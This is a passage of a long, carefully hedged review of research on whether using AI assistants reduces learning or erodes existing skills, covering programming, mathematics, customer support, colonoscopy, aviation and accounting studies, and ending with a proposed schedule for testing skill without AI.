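The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.01).

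The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. AI did seem to help people finish, since all 26 developers with it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix. The median developer without AI encountered three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. To fix some of these errors, developers had to work out how Trio behaves. For example, Python prints a warning if a program starts a certain kind of function but never waits for it to finish, and the quiz tested that idea. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question,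 and they didn't vary how many errors people encountered.

The two groups were not perfectly matched. On a short test of related concepts beforehand, six people in the group without AI got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group was quicker on the warm-up exercise, and adjusting for warm-up time hardly changed the result. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second despite stricter warnings. The researchers then recruited from another platform and checked screen recordings.

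A more serious limitation is that participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether such a quiz predicts long-term skill. The older memory experiments give some reason to think the gap could widen, because people who find practice harder often remember more later. The gap could also disappear if everyone forgot Trio within a month. The quiz also didn't require anyone to write or repair a program, so it is weaker evidence about practical debugging than about understanding.

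The assistant was also a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since people sometimes reread the instructions and thought about the task while writing a question. That seems likely for anyone who delegates the whole job, but the trial did not test it. The size of the loss may also depend on motive. These developers received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, while someone who needs Trio for their job has more reason to study the assistant's code.

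Some participants noticed that they had learned less. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the developers who had AI into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
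|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
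| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Code, then questions | Got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Piet's way of working is closest to delegation and Esme's to conceptual inquiry. The people who scored lowest were also the slowest and sent the assistant many messages, so interacting with an AI a lot is not enough to learn from it. Copying out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help either, since developers who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

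The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that good habits remove the harm, because the developers chose their own patterns. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio, or may have already known enough to ask good questions. The group without AI also included people who would have delegated everything if they could, so the 69% might look poor compared with only the keen developers in that group. Each pattern also contains only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change its average considerably. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores.

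### Taking the AI away after ten minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Some participants solved problems with an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given it the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and participants were given three more problems to solve alone. The other participants worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on getting them right.

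The results for the last three problems, after the researchers had excluded some participants, were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems than those who had not, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also skipped more problems, though in Experiment 2 that difference could be due to chance.

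Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. Together with a check for inattentive participants, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. In Experiment 2, the researchers based exclusions on a short test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

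The people who had used AI might have done worse because they had missed out on practice or because they were less willing to try. Since a skipped problem counts as unsolved, a rough way to separate the two is to look only at the problems people attempted:

share of attempted problems solved = share solved / (1 − share skipped)

With skipped problems removed, the solve rate is 71% after AI and 82% without it in Experiment 1, 79% and 83% in Experiment 2, and 83% and 90% in Experiment 3. Removing them shrinks the gaps from 16, 6 and 13 points to about 11, 4 and 7. By this measure, skipping accounts for between a third and a half of the difference, and wrong answers account for the rest.

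Skipped problems and wrong answers do not fully separate persistence from ability. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has no idea how to solve a problem may also skip it, and someone who has lost interest may type a careless answer instead. Paying people for correct answers to the last three problems would help distinguish low effort from lack of skill. If the gap disappeared, low effort would be the more likely cause.

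Lost practice is a plausible reason for the remaining gap. The people without AI had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading problems, and in the fraction experiments they saw the correct solution after each mistake. The AI users could have skipped all that work. Most adults learned fractions at school, so the practice probably refreshed an old skill more than it created a new one. The experiments don't show that ten minutes with an AI damaged an existing ability, because they had no comparison group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated. If such a group did as badly as the AI users, the AI's only harm would have been replacing practice.

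Losing the assistant suddenly may also have annoyed people. In Experiment 2, the researchers gave the other group a panel of worked solutions and removed it at the same point, but losing it was a much smaller setback because participants had already seen the solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who rarely struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They did not test either idea directly.

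At the end of Experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% said they had mainly used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the last three problems, those who mainly got hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who didn't use the assistant solved 89%. The group that never had AI solved 77%. The pattern looks like Shen and Tamkin's, but the way people used the assistant may not explain all of it. People who ignored the assistant had practised in the same way as people who never had one, yet they scored 12 percentage points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and the easy three-question test beforehand didn't detect this. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

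### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to decide who gets which kind. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without notes or computers, in which each question closely matched a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards grades, so the students had more reason to try than Liu's participants did.

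The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The last had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, notes from teachers on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Adding the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average for students without AI gives these scores:

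| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored about 50% higher than the no-AI group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. Its effect on the exam plausibly ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so the guided tutor avoided most or all of the harm but had no measurable benefit there. Someone who saw only the practice scores would have thought the GPT Tutor students knew far more mathematics than the others.

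Bastani and colleagues conclude that students learned less mainly because they used GPT Base as a crutch, rather than because it taught them mistakes. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. Students did much worse on practice problems that it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but those errors had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Liu's experiments also support the crutch explanation, since the assistant there had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

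Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the right solutions and also withheld them from students, so the comparison can't show which feature protected students. The exam also came minutes after practice, so the study didn't measure how much either group remembered later. Students misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

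Other mathematics studies have found gains. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). Only those with ChatGPT's hints improved clearly more than those without help. The difference between the two kinds of hints could be due to chance, but this does not show that they work equally well. Learners received fixed hints and could not ask ChatGPT to do the rest of the work.

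Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) included a delayed test in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Their AI tutor helped students recover from mistakes during practice. Delayed results were most promising when the researchers combined the tutor with a rule that students must get three questions in a row right, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised. The rule alone did not improve delayed results.

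### Customer support during AI outages

The main evidence that people can learn from an AI over months comes from a workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, change or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled gained the most.

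New support agents without AI took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5 resolved issues per hour, while those who had it from the start took two months. The second group may have learned faster, or the AI may have been doing part of the job. Technical failures helped to separate these explanations, because agents sometimes had to work for minutes or hours without the AI's suggestions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used the AI still finished chats an estimated 15% to 25% faster during these outages than they had before it arrived. The improvement was small when an outage came one month after an agent got access, and larger after three months. Agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions from the beginning kept their speed during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster than before the AI. Ordinary experience is therefore unlikely to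 explain the improvement, because both groups were gaining experience.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the AI was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, so the figures, taken literally, mean that agents worked faster without the AI than with it. More likely, the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, or the chats during outages were different. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only how long it took. A shorter chat could mean that the agent diagnosed the problem sooner or gave a worse answer.

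Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions. Those who followed them more closely may have been keener to improve, like the developers who asked about concepts. Still, the gain grew over time, which is reasonable evidence that some agents learned something they could use without the AI.

### Novices learning security

Researchers have studied how beginners in security use AI in more detail than what they can do afterwards. The largest study, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), followed 309 students through a 15-week university course in which they solved CTF-style exercises with help from an AI tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to guide students with questions. It had access to the student's current file and recent commands, but not to the solutions.

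The students sent 142,526 messages, and only 3.5% asked for a full solution. In the campus contest, by contrast, delegation was the most common approach. The tutor usually refused to give full solutions, which may have discouraged students from asking. Students may also have asked another chatbot for them. The course rules forbade this, but the researchers couldn't check.

Just under half of the conversations had more than three messages, and Tompkins and colleagues used a statistical model to divide these into two styles. In "reactive" conversations, students tended to start out confused, then paste in code and errors and wait for an explanation. In "proactive" ones, they asked specific questions or tried something first and asked the tutor to check it. Students completed at least as many exercises after proactive conversations as after reactive ones in every part of the course. The gap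 grew from under 1% on introductory material to 14.3% on the most advanced.

Tompkins and colleagues acknowledge that students can complete an exercise without learning from it, and that stronger students may simply ask better questions. Because the tutor was available throughout, completion also measured assisted performance. The result is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the Othello experiments, in which players who reasoned aloud to an assistant tended to do better in later games without it.

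In one of the studies in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged whether six emails were phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into giving away information such as a password. Each person judged three emails with an AI and three without, and the order was random. Accuracy tended to rise over the session, even for people who had the AI first and then worked alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI taught people something. But nobody judged all six emails without AI, so people might have improved just as much from practice alone. Three emails are also too few to measure anyone's skill well.

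In their other study, 24 people with a background in computing looked for attacks in records of network traffic. They all worked alone first and then with AI, so the study didn't measure what they could do alone afterwards. In a questionnaire, 40% reported learning a significant amount, compared with 15% in the phishing study.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one beginner for almost a year. She was a computing student who had never tried hacking, and is one of the paper's two authors. She used an AI agent to attempt CTF puzzles, and the paper compares her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same national challenge. It reports that the agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview and a structure to follow, but raises concerns about dependence. Because she used the agent for both sets of puzzles, her results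 are weak evidence of her own skill.

The study suggests a benefit that short experiments would miss. Someone who learns less from each puzzle with AI might still learn more over a year if they would otherwise have given up in the first week. But one enthusiastic student can't show how many beginners would stay, and the picoCTF record doesn't show how much its returning users learned, because nobody tested them without AI.

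### Why the results differ

The main studies with a usable comparison differ in how much work the AI left to the user, what feedback the user received and when the researchers measured unassisted performance:

| Study | What the user had to do | Feedback during the work | When AI was absent | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Write two programs, which the AI could write for them | Error messages and the program's output | Minutes later | Lower quiz scores than the no-AI group |
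| Liu and colleagues | Solve problems, or ask the AI for each answer | Correct solution after a mistake in the fraction experiments | Immediately afterwards | Fewer problems solved than the no-AI group |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solve problems, or ask for answers that were often wrong | The chatbot's replies | Later in the same session | Lower exam scores than the no-AI group |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Work out the answer from hints | Hints based on teachers' solutions | Later in the same session | No clear difference from the no-AI group |
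| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Use, change or ignore suggested replies | The customer's response | During outages over several months | Faster chats than before the AI |

The best-supported explanation is that people learn less when an AI can do the whole task for them. In three sets of randomised experiments, people did worse on unassisted work shortly after using such an assistant. The experiments covered programming, short mathematics and reading problems, and school mathematics. The evidence that guidance prevents this harm is more limited and comes mainly from one school, though the gains from fixed hints in Pardos and Bhandari's experiment are consistent with this effect. The patterns of use in the other trials are also consistent with it, but they are weaker evidence because people chose how to use the AI.

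This explanation may also account for part of the customer support result. Even when the AI was working, it typically made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed an average of only 38% of the suggestions it did make, so they were still doing much of the work themselves. But the amount of AI output people accept cannot fully explain how much they learn, because the agents who followed the most suggestions seemed to learn the most, while the developers who handed over the most code seemed to learn the least.

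Feedback might explain the difference. A support agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and, if it worked, can use a similar reply next time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn partly this way. A developer who pastes in a working program finds out only that it runs. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies gave some AI users more feedback than others while keeping the rest of the help the same.

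Time is another possible explanation. Support agents gained little that they could use during outages in the first month, so an hour-long experiment would have missed what they learned later. But more months of delegation could also mean more missed practice. The kind of skill may matter too, since it is probably easier to pick up a useful phrase by reading it than to learn debugging by reading a finished program. Researchers have not tested any of these explanations by varying one and holding the others constant.

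If Piet keeps pasting exercises into the assistant, he'll be working much like the people who learned least in the trials, with an AI that can do all the work and a scoreboard that shows only that the flag is right. A tutor that gives hints would leave him more of the work. We don't know whether he would then learn as much web security as someone practising without AI, because none of the security studies compared two such groups on exercises they had to solve alone.

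## Whether existing skills decay when an AI takes over

Piet may have little knowledge of web security to lose, but many people who now delegate to an AI used to do the work well themselves. Suppose a tester named Marta examined websites by hand for ten years and has let an agent do it for the past year. If she could no longer find a flaw such as directory traversal without the agent, that would be *skill decay*, the loss of an ability, usually through lack of use. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though the missed practice adds up.

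A poor result without AI is not enough to show decay, because three other things can look like it:

| What happened | How it might look in web security | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Marta used to find such flaws alone and now can't, even when she tries | A better unassisted result from before she used the agent |
| The skill never formed | Piet has always pasted in the exercise | No unassisted success at any time |
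| Less effort | Marta could still find the flaw but gives up early because the agent usually does it | Her results recover when she has a good reason to try |
| The job changed | Marta's knowledge concerns software that websites no longer use | She still does well on the old kind of website |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. In Liu's experiments, people skipped more problems after losing their AI assistant, and it was hard to tell whether this came from low effort or lack of ability.

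### How unused skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, summarised in *Forgetting*, found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. The average loss ranged from almost nothing right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss that large would put an average performer in roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short periods, so the figure for long gaps is uncertain.

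Physical skills tend to last longer than mental ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which ones they had done, calculating in their heads and recognising when something was wrong.

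Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills come from repeating an action until it needs no thought, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and consider the situation. Feedback may matter too, since a pilot who drifts off course can see the needle move and correct it, but may get no reminder from the panel after forgetting a step. American flying rules reflect the difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

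Forgetting is seldom complete. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. He measured what remained as *savings*:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

After a month, relearning still took him about a fifth less time than learning had originally. The usual explanation is that some of a memory survives even when it is too weak to recall unprompted. If the same is true of security testing, Marta could fail a test after a year away and still get back to her old standard much faster than Piet could reach it.

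These studies mostly concern people who stopped using a skill altogether. Someone who works with an AI usually still sees the task and does parts of it, so their skill could decay more slowly.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI use can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

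*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

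Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60. Detection fell at all four centres.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of examinations in the study, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors with a heavier workload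 may have been more tired or had less time. But the rise is poor evidence of a heavier workload, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and doctors may have been doing these in place of screening ones.

A more serious problem is that the patients may have changed. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. One reason to suspect this is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. But the figures also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that trials may have exaggerated the tools' benefit because the doctors working without AI had already become worse.

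*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics also pointed to other results, which did not clearly get worse, as a reason to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

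Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Osmani doubted that clinicians with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be less effort, the third row of the table above, which a doctor might reverse by deciding to look harder.

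Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the reply, and to other critics. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They did not address the change in workload in their reply.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Two other studies found no such drop:

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
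|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | On days between AI-assisted work | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After the AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | After the AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Japan | One centre, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |

The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The 13 doctors in the study performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Both changes in the table could be due to chance. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change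 ranges from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than lost skill, although doctors could also have relearned during the last phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been at little risk of this harm. The AI did not improve their detection while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

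The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish design because doctors kept alternating between rooms with and without AI. It compared 4,712 matched patients. But doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, one of its authors says the study found no evidence of deskilling but still advises caution. Together, the three studies make a general loss of skill in colonoscopy look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

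### Accountants who lost their software

The colonoscopy studies followed doctors for months or a few years, but *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examined a Finnish company whose accountants had used a specialised program for over a decade. The program, which was conventional software rather than modern AI, tracked equipment and other long-lasting assets, calculated how much value they lost each year and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

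The accountants struggled to do the calculations by hand. They had been unable to list everything the new system would need, because they didn't know everything the old one did. One job that the old program had done automatically went undone until the numbers in the balance sheet didn't match, and by then the accountants had missed two years of entries.

This case illustrates what can happen, but it is weak evidence of decay. The researchers interviewed 16 people, and only three had used both systems. One of them, an accountant, had lost skills she used to have. Another had never done the work by hand before the old program arrived, so she had no manual skills to lose. The third was their manager. Nobody had tested any of them beforehand. Tax rules had also changed, and the accountants had paid little attention because the program applied them, so some of the knowledge they lacked was new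 rather than forgotten.

They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's forms into a spreadsheet and working out its logic from past results. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and paid the program's developer for advice. The researchers did not measure whether the accountant who had once known the work relearned it faster than her colleague learned it.

Skill decay is easy to notice only if somebody checks performance without the tool. *AI as Teammate* calls it the easiest kind of harm to notice, because performance falls where it used to be good, but nobody in the Finnish company had a reason to check. A later paper, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues' *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), concludes that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss.

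### Pilots' hands and pilots' reasoning

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they are also tested without it. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different automatic systems. The pilots were somewhat rusty but could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment, and 15 could fly to the radio beacon. But seven misjudged when to abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. When the researchers made an altimeter give false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude.

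Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and may lose them if they just let it run. But a pilot who was distracted that day could have made the same mistakes with no loss of skill. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't compare how well the same person flew before. Decay is still plausible, because all 16 said they had trained thoroughly in the older navigation methods and none had practised them recently.

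A larger study found that manual skill can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a landing approach without automatic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies' results don't conflict much, since a test of 126 people can detect a loss of skill that a test of 16 would miss. However, the long-haul pilots both flew less often and used automation more, so the study can't show how much of the loss automation caused.

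Debugging and security testing are more like navigating a plane than handling its controls, because they depend on keeping track of a situation and working out why something looks wrong. If the pattern seen in pilots also holds for this work, experts who delegate to AI should worry about losing these skills first, but studies of pilots can't establish that it does.

### Experienced developers and security testers

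There is little measured evidence for the common claim that programmers are losing their skills. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* described the evidence on software engineers as limited to self-reports and industry telemetry (data that software collects automatically). Telemetry can show that a project's code has changed, but not whether the people who used to write that code could still do so alone.

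Some papers claim more than their evidence supports. *Agents That Teach* (2026) refers to emerging evidence that developers' understanding, code reading and debugging are eroding. One of its two sources is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but all the developers in that experiment were using a library that was new to them, so the result is about failing to learn a new skill rather than losing an existing one.

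*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, makes a similar leap from problems facing beginners to skill atrophy. It quotes Anthropic's concern that AI could stunt junior engineers' development and leave them unable to check AI-written code. It also reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% from its peak in late 2022. If companies train fewer beginners, they may run short of experts later, but this fall in employment doesn't show whether today's experts are getting worse.

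*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analysed online discussions in which working developers described a collective loss of skill. One commenter described a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes experience that engineers gain by doing the work without it. These accounts show what worries developers, but people annoyed by AI may be more likely to post.

Self-reports could also understate the loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how much skill they have lost, and often play it down. The accountants, for example, did not notice their loss until the program was gone.

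The security studies in the previous section followed beginners and students, so they can't show what happens to an experienced tester like Marta.

### Which losses matter

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change in colonoscopy as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the intestine. Penttinen goes further in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, arguing that people must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. By the same reasoning, it does Marta little harm to forget the exact wording of a web request if an agent always writes it.

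Van de Sande and colleagues add that reallocation is unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading, and they recommend regular practice without it. Penttinen also sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. For example, an accountant who signs a tax report is legally responsible for it even if a program did the calculations.

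Defenders of the old skills reply that supervising an AI takes much the same ability as doing the work. The Finnish accounting manager disliked losing the program but thought that relearning the work had made his staff better at noticing when a number didn't make sense. The pilots' experience with the false altimeter also suggests that people need to reason well to deal with a problem once they've noticed it.

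How far the reply holds depends on what the supervisor has to check. If Marta's agent reports a flaw, she can rerun the attack to see whether it works, which takes much less skill than finding the flaw. If the agent reports that a website is safe, she has no attack to rerun and must judge whether it looked in the right places, which requires knowing where she would have looked herself. A more reliable agent makes this harder in one respect, because she gets less practice at catching its mistakes. Casner and colleagues cite growing evidence that people struggle to pay attention to a system that rarely fails.

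How quickly someone would need the skill back also matters. A pilot with a faulty altimeter has no time to relearn anything, whereas the accountants had months once they knew there was a problem. Marta could let her manual testing lapse if her only worry were a client who bans AI and gives her a month's notice. But if she signs the agent's reports, she needs enough of the skill now to recognise a bad one.

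## How to test whether skill is growing or shrinking

Marta would have to work without the agent to find out whether she could still recognise a bad report, because she can't judge that from a year of successful ones. A single attempt wouldn't be enough, since a good result might come from a lucky choice of problems, and a poor one might mean that she was never much good at that kind of problem. A fuller test has six parts, each of which rules out a different explanation for the result.

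### The six parts

The test starts with a *baseline*, a set of problems that people solve without AI before they begin using it. Without a baseline, a high score later might only reflect skill they already had, and a low score might only reflect skill they never had. Someone who already relies on AI can't go back and measure one. Marta can measure how her skill changes from now on, but not how much of it she lost last year.

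After that, people take a test without AI every month or so. Each test needs new problems, so that nobody can succeed by remembering the answers. The tests also have to be about equally hard, or the score may change only because the questions did. The simplest way to match them is to collect all the problems at the start and divide them into sets at random. A better way is to have other people try the problems without AI first, then give each set the same mix of easy and hard ones.

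People could still pass these probes by following a memorised procedure. Near-transfer problems, like the later Othello puzzles that Li and colleagues set, rule this out by keeping the idea but changing its form. In web security, for example, a server might take the file name from a cookie (a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request) instead of from the address. Somebody who has only memorised what to type in the address bar will get stuck.

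A retest some weeks after the last practice can show whether people did well only because the material was fresh. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks, so it couldn't rule this out.

The fifth part tests whether people can check an AI's work. An examiner plants errors in about half of a set of the AI's reports or repairs, then gives people the whole set to check. This rules out the possibility that someone gets good results with AI only because the AI was right. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved their work on 18 tasks. On another problem, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, people using AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than people working without it.

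The score has to allow for false alarms:

error-finding score = share of planted errors found − share of sound outputs wrongly rejected

If Marta catches eight of ten planted errors and rejects two of ten sound reports, she scores 80% − 20%, or 60 points. Someone who rejects everything scores 0, because they catch every error but also reject every sound report. Kearns and colleagues recommend having students analyse incorrect AI output but don't report testing this, so it is unclear how well such a score would predict someone's work as a supervisor.

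Finally, people explain one of their solutions aloud and answer questions about it, which makes lucky guesses and copied steps easier to detect. An examiner might ask Hana why her first request failed and what she would try if the server blocked the disguised characters too.

Low effort could still explain a poor result on any of these parts, so examiners should give people a reason to try, such as payment for correct answers.

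### A schedule for one learner

Suppose Esme wants to know whether she is learning web security while she uses her AI assistant. She asks a friend to collect 160 short exercises. In each one, she reads a small piece of a website's code and explains what is wrong with it and how an attacker could use the flaw. The friend shuffles the exercises into eight sets of 20, and each set takes about an hour. While she works on a set, Esme can read ordinary documentation, but she switches off all AI, including code completion and search summaries.

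| Week | What Esme does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two sets without AI, on different days |
| 1–12 | Ordinary practice with the assistant, keeping a record of her results |
| 4 and 8 | One new set each time, without AI |
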